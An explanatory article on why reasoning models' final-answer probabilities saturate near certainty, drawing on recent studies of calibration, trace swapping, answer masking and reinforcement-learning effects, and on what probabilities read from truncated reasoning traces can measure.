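# Why final-answer probabilities saturate in reasoning models, and what truncated reasoning traces can measure instead

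## What is an answer-option probability, and what is it used for?

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for every piece of text it could write next, including the letters A, B, C and D. An answer-option probability is the probability the model assigns to one of these letters at the position where the answer is due. It gives more detail than the chosen letter alone, because a model can answer B with a probability of 0.51 or 0.98.

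Answer-option probabilities are less useful for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. By the time the reasoning ends, the model usually assigns nearly all the probability to one letter, whether or not that letter is right. One proposed remedy is to stop the reasoning partway, make the model answer, and measure the probabilities at that point.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step its final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

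$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the four letters have the following (invented) logits.

| Option | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all four changes nothing. Each additional point by which one option leads another multiplies the odds in its favor by $e$, about 2.72. Widening the gaps therefore shifts probability to the top option. With logits of 10, 5, 0 and −5, the order of the options is the same, but A now has a probability of 0.993 and the other three together have less than one percent. Dividing all the logits by a number greater than 1, called the temperature, narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution.

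The model's actual softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so tokens such as "The" or a line break also get some probability. The valid-option mass is the total probability of the allowed letters. If it were 90% in the example, A's raw probability would be 0.58, and rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to 1 would give 0.64 again.

### Readings with and without a trace

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, then a special end-of-thinking token, and then the answer. Some models can also skip the reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open models used in much of the research on this subject, describes a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode in the same model. In non-thinking mode, the reasoning block stays empty. This makes it possible to measure answer-option probabilities with and without reasoning using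 the same weights.

Let $x$ be the question with its instructions and options, $r$ the trace and $y$ the answer. Then $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer with no trace, and $p(y \mid x, r)$ is its probability after one particular trace. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's confidence as the second of these, the probability of the token that states the decision, given everything the model wrote before it.

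There is a third quantity that is easy to confuse with both. A model samples its traces at random, so another run on the same question gives another $r$. Averaging over the possible traces gives

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

If seven of ten runs end in B and three in C, each with more than 0.99 on its own letter, then every reading is close to certain, but the average probability of B is about 0.7. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between uncertainty about a question, which researchers often estimate by sampling several answers, and uncertainty about the answer at the end of a single reasoning path. The average $\bar p(y \mid x)$ can also differ from the no-trace reading $p(y \mid x)$, since reasoning often changes the answer.

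### Why evaluators want a graded number

Accuracy needs only a mark of right or wrong for each item. Other jobs need more.

The most practical of these uses is abstention. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer answers and, one hopes, fewer errors among them. Questions that fall below it can go to a larger model or a human, as Yaldiz and colleagues suggest. The order of the scores is useful even without a threshold, because a team with time to check only fifty answers out of a thousand can pick the fifty with the lowest confidence.

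Graded scores can also detect effects too small to change any answer. Suppose rewording a prompt lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.81 to 0.66 on many items. The correct option is still the most likely one, so accuracy stays the same even though the rewording affected the model.

Option probabilities can also be compared with the spread of human answers on questions where people disagree. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 crowdworkers labelled each item, typically judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If 60 people chose one label and 40 another, a model that gives the first a probability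 of 0.99 matches the majority label but doesn't reflect the disagreement.

The last use is statistical. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the noise in an average test score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the model's answers. Let $q_i$ be the model's chance of getting question $i$ right. Over $n$ independently drawn questions, with one sampled answer each, the variance of the average is

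$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{n}$$

In Miller's example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from sampling the answers. Reading the probability of the correct letter directly from the model removes the second term, while sampling each question $K$ times divides it by $K$. Four samples per question therefore cut the total variance by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

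Miller recommends next-token probabilities only for tests in which the model answers without a chain of thought. Where the answer needs one, he recommends sampling each question $K$ times and averaging, with $K$ large enough that the remaining answer noise is small compared with the variation between questions. He also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. In his true/false example, temperature zero rounds every $q_i$ to 0 or 1 and triples the variance that resampling cannot remove, from 1/12 to 1/4. The condition matters because the trace $r$ is itself sampled at random, so $p(y \mid x, r)$ depends on which trace was drawn. If that probability is always near 0 or 1, it gives little more information than grading the answer letter.

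### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two largely independent ways. It is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scale. A rule such as "send anything under 90% to a human" needs calibration if the 90% is meant to be the chance that an answer is right, while picking out the fifty answers most likely to be wrong needs only discrimination.

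Four measures recur in the literature:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after the evaluator has grouped the answers into bins by confidence and weighted each bin by its size.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination.
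- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5.
- The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) concerns what happens to the error rate as the evaluator discards the least confident answers first. It is the improvement over discarding at random, divided by the improvement that a perfect ordering would bring.

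For example, a model might answer seven of ten questions correctly, and we could score its confidence in two ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) here uses ten equal-width bins.

| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on all ten answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 on the seven right answers, 0.97 on the three wrong | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |

The first score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The second is badly overconfident, but discarding every answer it scores below 0.98 leaves exactly the seven right ones. The first still gets the better Brier score, although that measure is supposed to reflect both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

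Calibrated forecasts can differ in how well they tell outcomes apart. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells statisticians' argument from the 1970s and 1980s about two calibrated weather forecasters. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while the other gives only 0% or 100% and is always correct. Real systems show a milder form of this gap between calibration and the ability to tell outcomes apart. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which a model's confidence hardly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) finds that the best-calibrated methods are not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

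Option probabilities were fairly well calibrated in earlier work, at least for models that answered immediately. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on questions with lettered options and no reasoning before the letter. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, and calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration clearly worse. An earlier study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), had found T5 and similar models poorly calibrated, so the good result does not apply to language models in general.

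Pretraining should plausibly improve calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could reduce its training loss just by lowering its confidence, and they argue that pretraining makes such easy improvements. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct option uses the same kind of loss, and Yaldiz and colleagues found that it improved calibration substantially. Reinforcement learning, however, usually rewards the answer itself, not how well its probability matches the odds of being right. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and found them badly miscalibrated, although a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Nakkiran and colleagues found that both reinforcement-learning-based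 instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting broke calibration, but they measured it from repeated sampled answers rather than option probabilities.

### Saturation, checkpoints and commitment

Option probabilities are saturated when they are so close to 0 or 1 on nearly every item that they hardly differ between items. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question from three Qwen3 models, on a commonsense quiz and a content-moderation task, and counted how often the chosen option had a probability above 0.99. The share ranged from 94.6% to 99.9%, depending on the model and task. On the quiz, the smallest model exceeded 0.99 in 97.6% of its runs, but in a separate test on the same dataset it answered only about 67% of the questions correctly. The main suspected cause of saturation is that the trace has usually reached a conclusion before the answer position.

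The softmax makes saturated probabilities look more alike than the logits behind them. With only two options, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit lead of 4.6 and a probability of 0.9999 to a lead of 9.2, so doubling the lead raises the probability by less than 0.01. Such small differences could still rank right answers above wrong ones, as in the second row of the table above, but whether they do has to be tested empirically.

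A checkpoint is a point in the trace where the evaluator cuts off the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. This answer is called a forced answer, and the corresponding reading is $p(y \mid x, r_{\le t})$, where $r_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the trace. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models that also take images, audio or video, cuts traces at fixed counts between 128 and 2,048 tokens. Chen and colleagues instead divided each trace into ten segments along sentence boundaries, which gave eleven readings, from no reasoning to the full trace.

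At the full length of the trace, the checkpoint reading is the full-trace reading. At $t = 0$ it should be $p(y \mid x)$, but this depends on the prompt. Several models in *S1Arena-MM* have slightly different prompts for an empty thought and for thinking switched off, and they were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with the empty thought.

Commitment is the point after which the forced answers stay equal to the model's final answer. With $\hat y_t$ for the forced answer at $t$ and $\hat y_T$ for the final one,

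$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \hat y_s = \hat y_T \ \text{for all } s \ge t \,\}$$

Suppose the forced answers at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of a trace are C, B, C, B and B. The measured commitment point is 75%, even though B first appeared at 25%. With checkpoints this far apart, the real switch could have come anywhere after the halfway mark. The definition doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. In an example from Welch and colleagues, a model had to read a length from an image and answered 3 inches when the correct length was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose steeply as the trace converged on it, and ended up higher than when the same model gave the same answer without reasoning.

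## Why does a finished reasoning trace push the probability towards 0 or 1?

After a full reasoning trace, models are usually nearly certain of their answer, whatever the question. Yaldiz and colleagues ran each question 64 times at temperature 1, so the runs could differ. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a probability above 0.99 for each model and task. The quiz is CommonsenseQA, and the moderation task is OpenAI Moderation, in which the model labels a message safe or unsafe.

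| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.62% | 99.80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.93% | 94.62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.85% | 97.16% |

The models were not accurate enough to justify these rates. In the paper's accuracy tests, they answered only 67% to 81% of the quiz questions and 74% to 82% of the moderation items correctly. If a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. On the quiz, this gives a rough estimate of 97% for both the 1.7B model (67.5 + 29.9) and the 8B model (80.5 + 16.8), even though the 8B model's accuracy was 13 percentage points higher.

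A developer predicted this problem in a May 2024 post on OpenAI's forum, *Thought/answer pattern while evaluating confidence from logprobs*. The developer was sorting news headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports and Arts, following an OpenAI tutorial that suggests setting confidence thresholds on class probabilities. When the prompt asked for only the category, a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra got 99.09% for Art and 0.91% for Sports. The developer wanted to add a chain of thought to get better answers, but expected that it would settle the category before the model output it, so the category's probability would be very high regardless. Scoring the thought and the category together wouldn't help either, because nobody knows the probabilities of the thoughts that would have led to the other categories.

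### Where the uncertainty goes

Most of a model's uncertainty can sit in those unwritten thoughts, and a little information theory shows how. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a distribution in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and four equally likely options have 2 bits. Now treat the trace $R$ and the answer $Y$ as random, since both can change from run to run. Before a run starts, the uncertainty about its answer is $H(Y \mid x)$, the entropy of $\bar p(y \mid x)$, the average over traces. Once a trace is complete, some uncertainty may remain at the answer position. Its average over traces is

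$$H(Y \mid x, R) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r)\big)$$

The difference between the two is the mutual information $I(Y; R \mid x)$, the amount that knowing the trace reveals about the answer. Rearranging gives

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; R \mid x) + H(Y \mid x, R)$$

A measurement taken after the full trace captures only the last term. If the trace settles the answer, that term is close to zero, however uncertain the model was at the start.

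Suppose that 100 runs on one question produce 70 traces that each give A a probability of 0.999 and 30 that each give B a probability of 0.999. The average probability of A is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.70, and a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropy within each trace is only 0.01 bits. The table compares this case with three other two-option cases.

| What the 100 traces give | Average for A | $H(Y \mid x)$ | $I(Y;R \mid x)$ | $H(Y \mid x,R)$ |
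|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 give A 0.999, 30 give B 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 70 give A 0.80, 30 give B 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| All give A 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| All give A 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

An evaluator who samples one trace and sees a probability of 0.999 for A can't tell whether the model would answer B in three runs out of ten, as in the top row, or almost never, as in the bottom row.

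A finished trace can push the probability towards 0 or 1 even if it contains no useful thinking. A model could write "I'll toss a coin weighted 70/30", write down the result, and then give the matching letter. Its final probability for that letter would be 0.999 every time, although the trace had added no information about the question. In the example, the continuation probability of A, meaning the share of runs that end in A when the model continues from a given point, starts at 0.70 and finishes at either 0.999 or 0.001. The final average over all the traces is still 0.70.

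The equation holds for every model, including one in the third row, so it can't explain saturation without a measurement of how the uncertainty divides. The 64-run experiment provides part of that measurement. When one of the quiz's five options has a probability of 0.99, at most about 0.10 bits of uncertainty can remain at the answer position, out of a possible 2.32. But the saturation rates don't show how often the 64 runs disagreed with one another, so on these figures alone the models could be in the top row on some questions and the bottom row on others.

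Other work suggests that the first term is often large. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, regularly overstated its confidence after a short answer. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, stayed reliable. They suggest that this is because sampling explores more of the model's distribution. Estimating $I(Y;R \mid x)$ in the equation above requires the same exploration.

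The trace may also release its information very unevenly. Mutual information adds up token by token:

$$I(Y; R \mid x) = \sum_t I(Y; R_t \mid x, R_{<t})$$

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2025), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, hypothesise that texts contain a few "forking tokens", where sampling a different token would lead the rest of the text towards a different outcome. If so, a few terms of the sum are large and most are close to zero. They point out that uncertainty measures that focus on the final answer ignore these intermediate steps.

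*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a similar jump in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems. The paper tracks the model's confidence in the final answer after each step of the trace, rescaled so that 0 is its confidence without a trace and 1 its confidence with the full trace. The rescaled values cluster near 0 and 1, and in most traces a single sentence moves the value from one end to the other. A rescaled 0 can correspond to a raw probability above 0, so the figures don't show how uncertain the model was before the jump.

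Even a perfect estimate of the average would be a limited measure of doubt. The 0.70 in the top row is the share of runs that end in A, which may differ from the chance that A is right. A model that makes the same mistake in every trace belongs in the bottom row. The average also depends on the sampling settings, since a lower temperature concentrates the runs on the most likely traces and can hide a split between answers.

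### Reasoning from the wrong question

Little uncertainty is left at the answer position, and Yaldiz and colleagues suspected that this is because the model only reads off the conclusion of its reasoning there. They call this an extraction step and tested this explanation by swapping traces.

The experiment started from a question that the model had answered with a confidence close to 1. It replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same dataset, chosen at random from those where the model had reached a different label. Staying within one dataset kept the style, subject matter and answer format similar. The model then answered again with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If the answer token reflected the model's own assessment of the question, the mismatch should have lowered the model's confidence.

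| Model | Answers that flipped, CommonsenseQA | Answers that flipped, OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.15% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.88% | 92.36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.42% | 96.85% |

When a trace was replaced with one from another question, nearly every answer switched to the label that the new trace supported, still with a probability extremely close to 1. For example, suppose the model first answered B to a question about where people keep a spare key. If its trace is replaced with one that discusses what a goldfish needs and concludes with D, the model answers D to the question about the key with near certainty. Once the trace $r$ is there, the question $x$ hardly affects the answer $y$, so $p(y \mid x, r)$ is almost the same as $p(y \mid r)$.

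The trace probably caused the effect, because the weights and the question stayed the same. It is less clear which part of the trace was responsible. When borrowed reasoning ends in "so the answer is D", the model could copy the letter without using the argument. The quiz results suggest this happened, since option D means different things in the goldfish question and the question about the key, and an argument for the first doesn't support the second. On the moderation task, the labels mean the same thing throughout, so the model could have followed either the argument or the label.

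The input is also odd, since a model doesn't normally reason about goldfish when the question is about keys. A more natural version would insert reasoning for a different option of the same question, once with its concluding sentence and once without.

### How much ranking quality does reasoning cost?

Probabilities near 0.999 on every answer would still be useful if the tiny differences between them ranked right answers above wrong ones. Welch and colleagues tested this ranking in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their four datasets cover pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), visual mathematics (MathVista) and expert-level problems (MMMU-Pro-Vision). The confidence score is the probability of the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For a one-token answer, it is that token's probability.

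The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. The first two columns of ratios come from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, first without and then with a prompt to think step by step. The third comes from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason.

| Dataset | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained | Mean trace of the reasoning-trained model (tokens) |
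|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 128 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 295 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 1,373 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 1,879 |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, against 63.6% for the version that didn't reason, yet its probabilities ranked the answers hardly better than chance. Prompted reasoning also made the ranking worse on the pet pictures, where it slightly lowered accuracy. The loss therefore doesn't depend on whether reasoning helps with the task. Welch and colleagues ran the prompted comparison on four models, and the ratio for answer probability fell in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The drops ranged from 0.08 for Gemma3-4B on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where the ratio was only 0.12 without reasoning, to 0.64 for Qwen3-VL-32B on the pet pictures.

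MMMU-Pro-Vision is an exception to the general pattern. Welch and colleagues describe the damage as worse in the reasoning-trained model than in the prompted one, but on this dataset the reasoning-trained model kept most of its ranking quality (0.357) and did much better than the prompted one (0.123). A related measure, the average negative log-probability of ten sampled answers, even improved with reasoning training, from 0.447 to 0.556. All the answers on this dataset were a single token, so of the four datasets it comes closest to reading the probability of an option letter. The exception shows that a long trace can leave useful differences between probabilities, though it doesn't overturn the fifteen or twenty results in the other direction.

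Prompted reasoning increased the expected calibration error of the answer probability in 13 of the 16 combinations. It reduced the error slightly or clearly in the other three, two of which were on the pet pictures.

### Is it the length of the trace or the answer inside it?

Longer traces do not seem to cause the saturation, even though they give the model more text to be consistent with. Welch and colleagues correlated the number of reasoning tokens with confidence across their instruction-tuned models, holding correctness fixed, and found that longer traces went with lower confidence. The table above fits this finding. The reasoning-trained model lost the most ranking quality on the pet pictures, where its traces averaged 128 tokens, and the least on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where they were nearly fifteen times as long.

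However, hard questions tend to produce both long traces and low confidence, so a negative correlation across questions doesn't rule out a rise in confidence as any one trace gets longer. Welch and colleagues cut the traces of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on MathVista at successive points and measured how far the probability of the eventual answer had risen above its value with no reasoning. The probability rose along the trace, at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

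Some of that rise is built into the measure, because the eventual answer is by definition the one that ended up most probable. But Welch and colleagues find that, on average, reasoning raises the probability of a wrong answer about as much as that of a right one, and they conclude that the added confidence isn't tied to correctness.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged, so an equal average rise doesn't by itself make the ranking worse. The ranking gets worse when scores rise by different amounts for reasons unrelated to correctness, for example when the scores of doubtful answers catch up with those of sure answers near the maximum of 1.

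Welch and colleagues attribute the inflation to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As the trace converges on a conclusion, the final answer becomes easy to predict from the preceding text, so its probability can't show whether the answer is correct or merely follows from the trace. They first counted how often the final answer already appeared in the trace. Answers that appeared more often had higher confidence, even among wrong answers alone. They illustrate this with Qwen3-VL-32B on OK-VQA, whose short free-form answers are easy to search for, and the correlation held across their models and datasets with prompted reasoning. Scores that don't come from answer probabilities, such as agreement across samples, showed almost no such correlation.

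This correlation could also arise because a model repeats an answer more when its confidence is well founded. To test this, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions whose traces contained the predicted answer and masked every exact occurrence of it in the traces. They left the final answer unchanged and recomputed its probability, so accuracy couldn't change. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They repeated the test on MathVista, again with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The table shows the rejection ratio for answer probability and for mean token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the answer's tokens.

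| Dataset and score | No reasoning | Full trace | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, answer probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA, mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |
| MathVista, answer probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista, mean token entropy | 0.526 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.010 |

For the answer-probability score on OK-VQA, hiding the answer in the trace closed about 94% of the gap between the full trace and no reasoning. Random masking closed about a fifth of the gap, so most of the recovery came from hiding the answer rather than from masking text in general. This is the best evidence that explicit mentions of an answer damage the ranking. The comparison with no reasoning is less direct than the others because the model gives some different answers when it doesn't reason (59.7% correct, against 57.7%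 with reasoning).

The result was much weaker on MathVista. Hiding the answer closed only about 21% of the gap for answer probability, and random masking made the ranking worse than leaving the trace intact. Welch and colleagues suggest that random masks may destroy steps the solution depends on. In mathematics, a model could also work out a hidden answer from the remaining text. For example, masking every "3" does little to hide the result if the trace still contains "12 apples shared between 4 children". Because the test masks only exact mentions of the answer, it probably understates the effect in such cases.

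In a smaller experiment on 200 MathVista questions, Welch and colleagues had the model reason and answer several times in a row, with all the earlier text kept in its context. The answer's log-probability was clearly below zero in the first round. From the second round on, it was close to zero, which means a probability close to 1. They report that the model became more likely to repeat itself but no more accurate.

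### How much is due to training?

Reasoning traces can't be the only source of extreme probabilities. The forum developer's prompt left no room for reasoning, yet Art still got a probability of 99.09% for a headline that mentions both tennis and music.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They compared base models (pretraining only), instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests) and reasoning models. The questions came from four multiple-choice tests, ranging from general knowledge to graduate-level science. Each prompt gave three solved examples and then asked for a single letter. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, even without writing any reasoning first. This pattern appeared in most of the model families they tested, though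 Mistral's models were an exception.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers would be expected to have this effect. Suppose that, after a certain kind of trace, A is right 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and let $q$ be the probability the model gives A. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1, whereas the expected log-likelihood used in pretraining, $0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q)$, is highest at $q = 0.7$.

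| Probability given to A | Expected reward for correctness | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 0.999 | 0.70 | −2.07 |

A model that answered A 70% of the time, matching A's true probability, would have an expected accuracy 12 points lower than one that always answered A. The pressure towards 1 never reverses, but it weakens as $q$ approaches 1, because changing the logits then barely changes the probability. Yaldiz and colleagues likewise argue that even a well-calibrated 0.7 on the correct option would go up each time a run earned a reward.

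They left the test of that prediction to future work, citing legal and computational constraints. The models they did train were saturated from the start. (Their paper uses "base" for the released Qwen3 models, which could already reason before the paper's own training.) They did show that reinforcement learning left the saturation in place. On the quiz, it raised the 1.7B model's accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered its calibration error by 5.5 points, roughly as expected if a model gets more answers right and its confidence stays the same. Yaldiz and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can only strengthen runs that the model produces, and almost none of the 64 runs had a moderate probability. The table shows that a reward for correctness wouldn't have favored such runs anyway.

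Supervised fine-tuning reduced the same model's calibration error from 29.9 to 7.4 points, but we can't tell whether the loss function or the missing reasoning trace made the difference. The fine-tuned models learned to answer directly, while the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned first. The paper's own remedy, which trains the probability of the answer token directly, produced a wider spread of confidence in models that still reasoned before answering, so a finished trace doesn't make saturation inevitable.

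Reasoning models also differ in whether their probabilities collapse. Müller and colleagues found collapsed probabilities in gpt-oss and in Magistral, Mistral's reasoning model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probabilities stayed spread out, and calibration was about as good as in base models or better. The Qwen3 result is hard to reconcile with the rates above 94% that Yaldiz and colleagues measured in smaller Qwen3 models. The two studies used different versions of Qwen3 and different questions, some of which were much harder in the newer study. Either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results.

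The method of reading the answer may also affect the probabilities. At first, the Qwen3 reasoning model gave no measurable probability to any of the four letters on 6,242 of 25,316 items. Müller and colleagues then raised the reasoning limit from 4,096 to 10,240 tokens and forced the output after the reasoning to be one of the letters, which left only 58 such items. Where the model would not naturally have written a letter next, some of the spread between A, B, C and D could reflect confusion about the format rather than doubt about the answer. This possibility would be easy to check by comparing items with high and low valid-option mass.

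Magistral needed different treatment because its reasoning almost never ended. Müller and colleagues stopped it at 4,096 tokens, trimmed any unfinished sentence, added a sentence saying that it should now give a single letter, and closed the reasoning themselves. Its probabilities therefore came from forced answers after truncated traces, but they were still saturated. Cutting a trace doesn't make the probabilities less extreme if the text before the cut already contains a conclusion.

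Müller and colleagues think the difference lies in how the models reason. They describe gpt-oss and Magistral as settling on one option early, and Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models as examining several. This would fit the extraction account if traces of the second kind often ended without a firm conclusion to extract, but a trace can examine several options and still end with "so it's C". It's also uncertain how early gpt-oss settles on an answer, because *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that gpt-oss-20b reached its final answer later in its traces than Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, although on different tasks. The differences between models follow the company that made them more closely than size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect the training pipeline. They present this as a hypothesis, because the companies haven't published enough about their training to test it.

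Separate evidence supports each cause, the trace and the training. Prompting Welch and colleagues' models to reason lowered their ranking quality even though the weights stayed fixed, so differences in training can't explain the drop. Instruction-tuned models give extreme probabilities even without a trace, so training has an effect too. How the two effects combine is unknown, because the swap and masking tests used only models that already had instruction or reasoning training. A model with only pretraining might follow a borrowed trace just as readily, or its probabilities might be less extreme.

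The evidence is also limited by model size. The swap test stopped at 8 billion parameters, and the masking results come from a single model of that size. The reinforcement learning in the swap-test paper also capped outputs at 256 tokens, far below the length of many reasoning traces. Müller and colleagues included gpt-oss-120b, but only observed its probabilities, without altering its traces. Separating the causes would require running the swap and masking tests on copies of one large pretrained model, saved before and after each stage of training.

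## Which measurements fail when the probabilities saturate?

Whatever its cause, saturation limits what an evaluator can do with the probabilities. In the simplest case, a small effect never shows up in them.

### Small effects

Suppose an evaluator adds a hint to a prompt, and the hint raises the log-odds of option A by 0.5. The log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of A, and with two options they equal the gap between the two logits. The same hint changes $p$ by very different amounts depending on the starting value of $p$.

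| Probability of A before | Log-odds before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.122 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.937 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.9939 | 0.0039 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.99939 | 0.00039 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.999939 | 0.000039 |

When the probability is already close to 1, the hint closes about 39% of the remaining gap, so each extra 9 in the starting probability (0.999 instead of 0.99, for example) makes the change ten times smaller.

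Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this. If A starts at 0.999 on 990 questions and at 0.50 on ten, the hint raises the average by only 0.0016, and about three quarters of that increase comes from the ten questions that started at 0.50.

Rounding can hide whatever difference remains. A log file with three decimals shows 0.999 both before and after the hint. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the numbers just below 1 are 0.0039 apart, so both probabilities round to exactly 1.

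Working in log-odds avoids the problem, because the shift is 0.5 in every row. But the evaluator needs the logits or log-probabilities of both options, and some providers return them only for the most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which reads yes/no verdicts from token probabilities, mentions a commercial API that returns at most 20 tokens. If the losing letter isn't among them, the evaluator can't calculate its log-odds.

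When the model writes a new trace after each change to the prompt, variation between traces can also hide the effect of the change. In the earlier case, 70% of traces give A a probability of 0.999 and 30% give B 0.999, so the log-odds of A are either +6.9 or −6.9, with a standard deviation of 6.3. If the hint adds 0.5 to the log-odds at the answer position, an evaluator comparing independent runs would need about 1,300 runs per condition before the shift equals two standard errors.

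The hint could also work through the trace. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of *concluding* A would raise the share of traces that conclude A from 70% to 79%, but every reading would still be 0.999 for one option or the other. Log-odds at the answer position can show this effect only through how often each answer comes up.

### Limits on false alarms

A safety filter has to catch harmful messages without blocking many harmless ones. Its operator might accept false alarms on 1% of harmless messages and look for the cut-off that gives this rate. But if 50 of 1,000 harmless messages have a recorded score of exactly 1, no cut-off gives the 10 false alarms the operator wants, because a cut-off at 1 produces 50 and any higher cut-off flags nothing.

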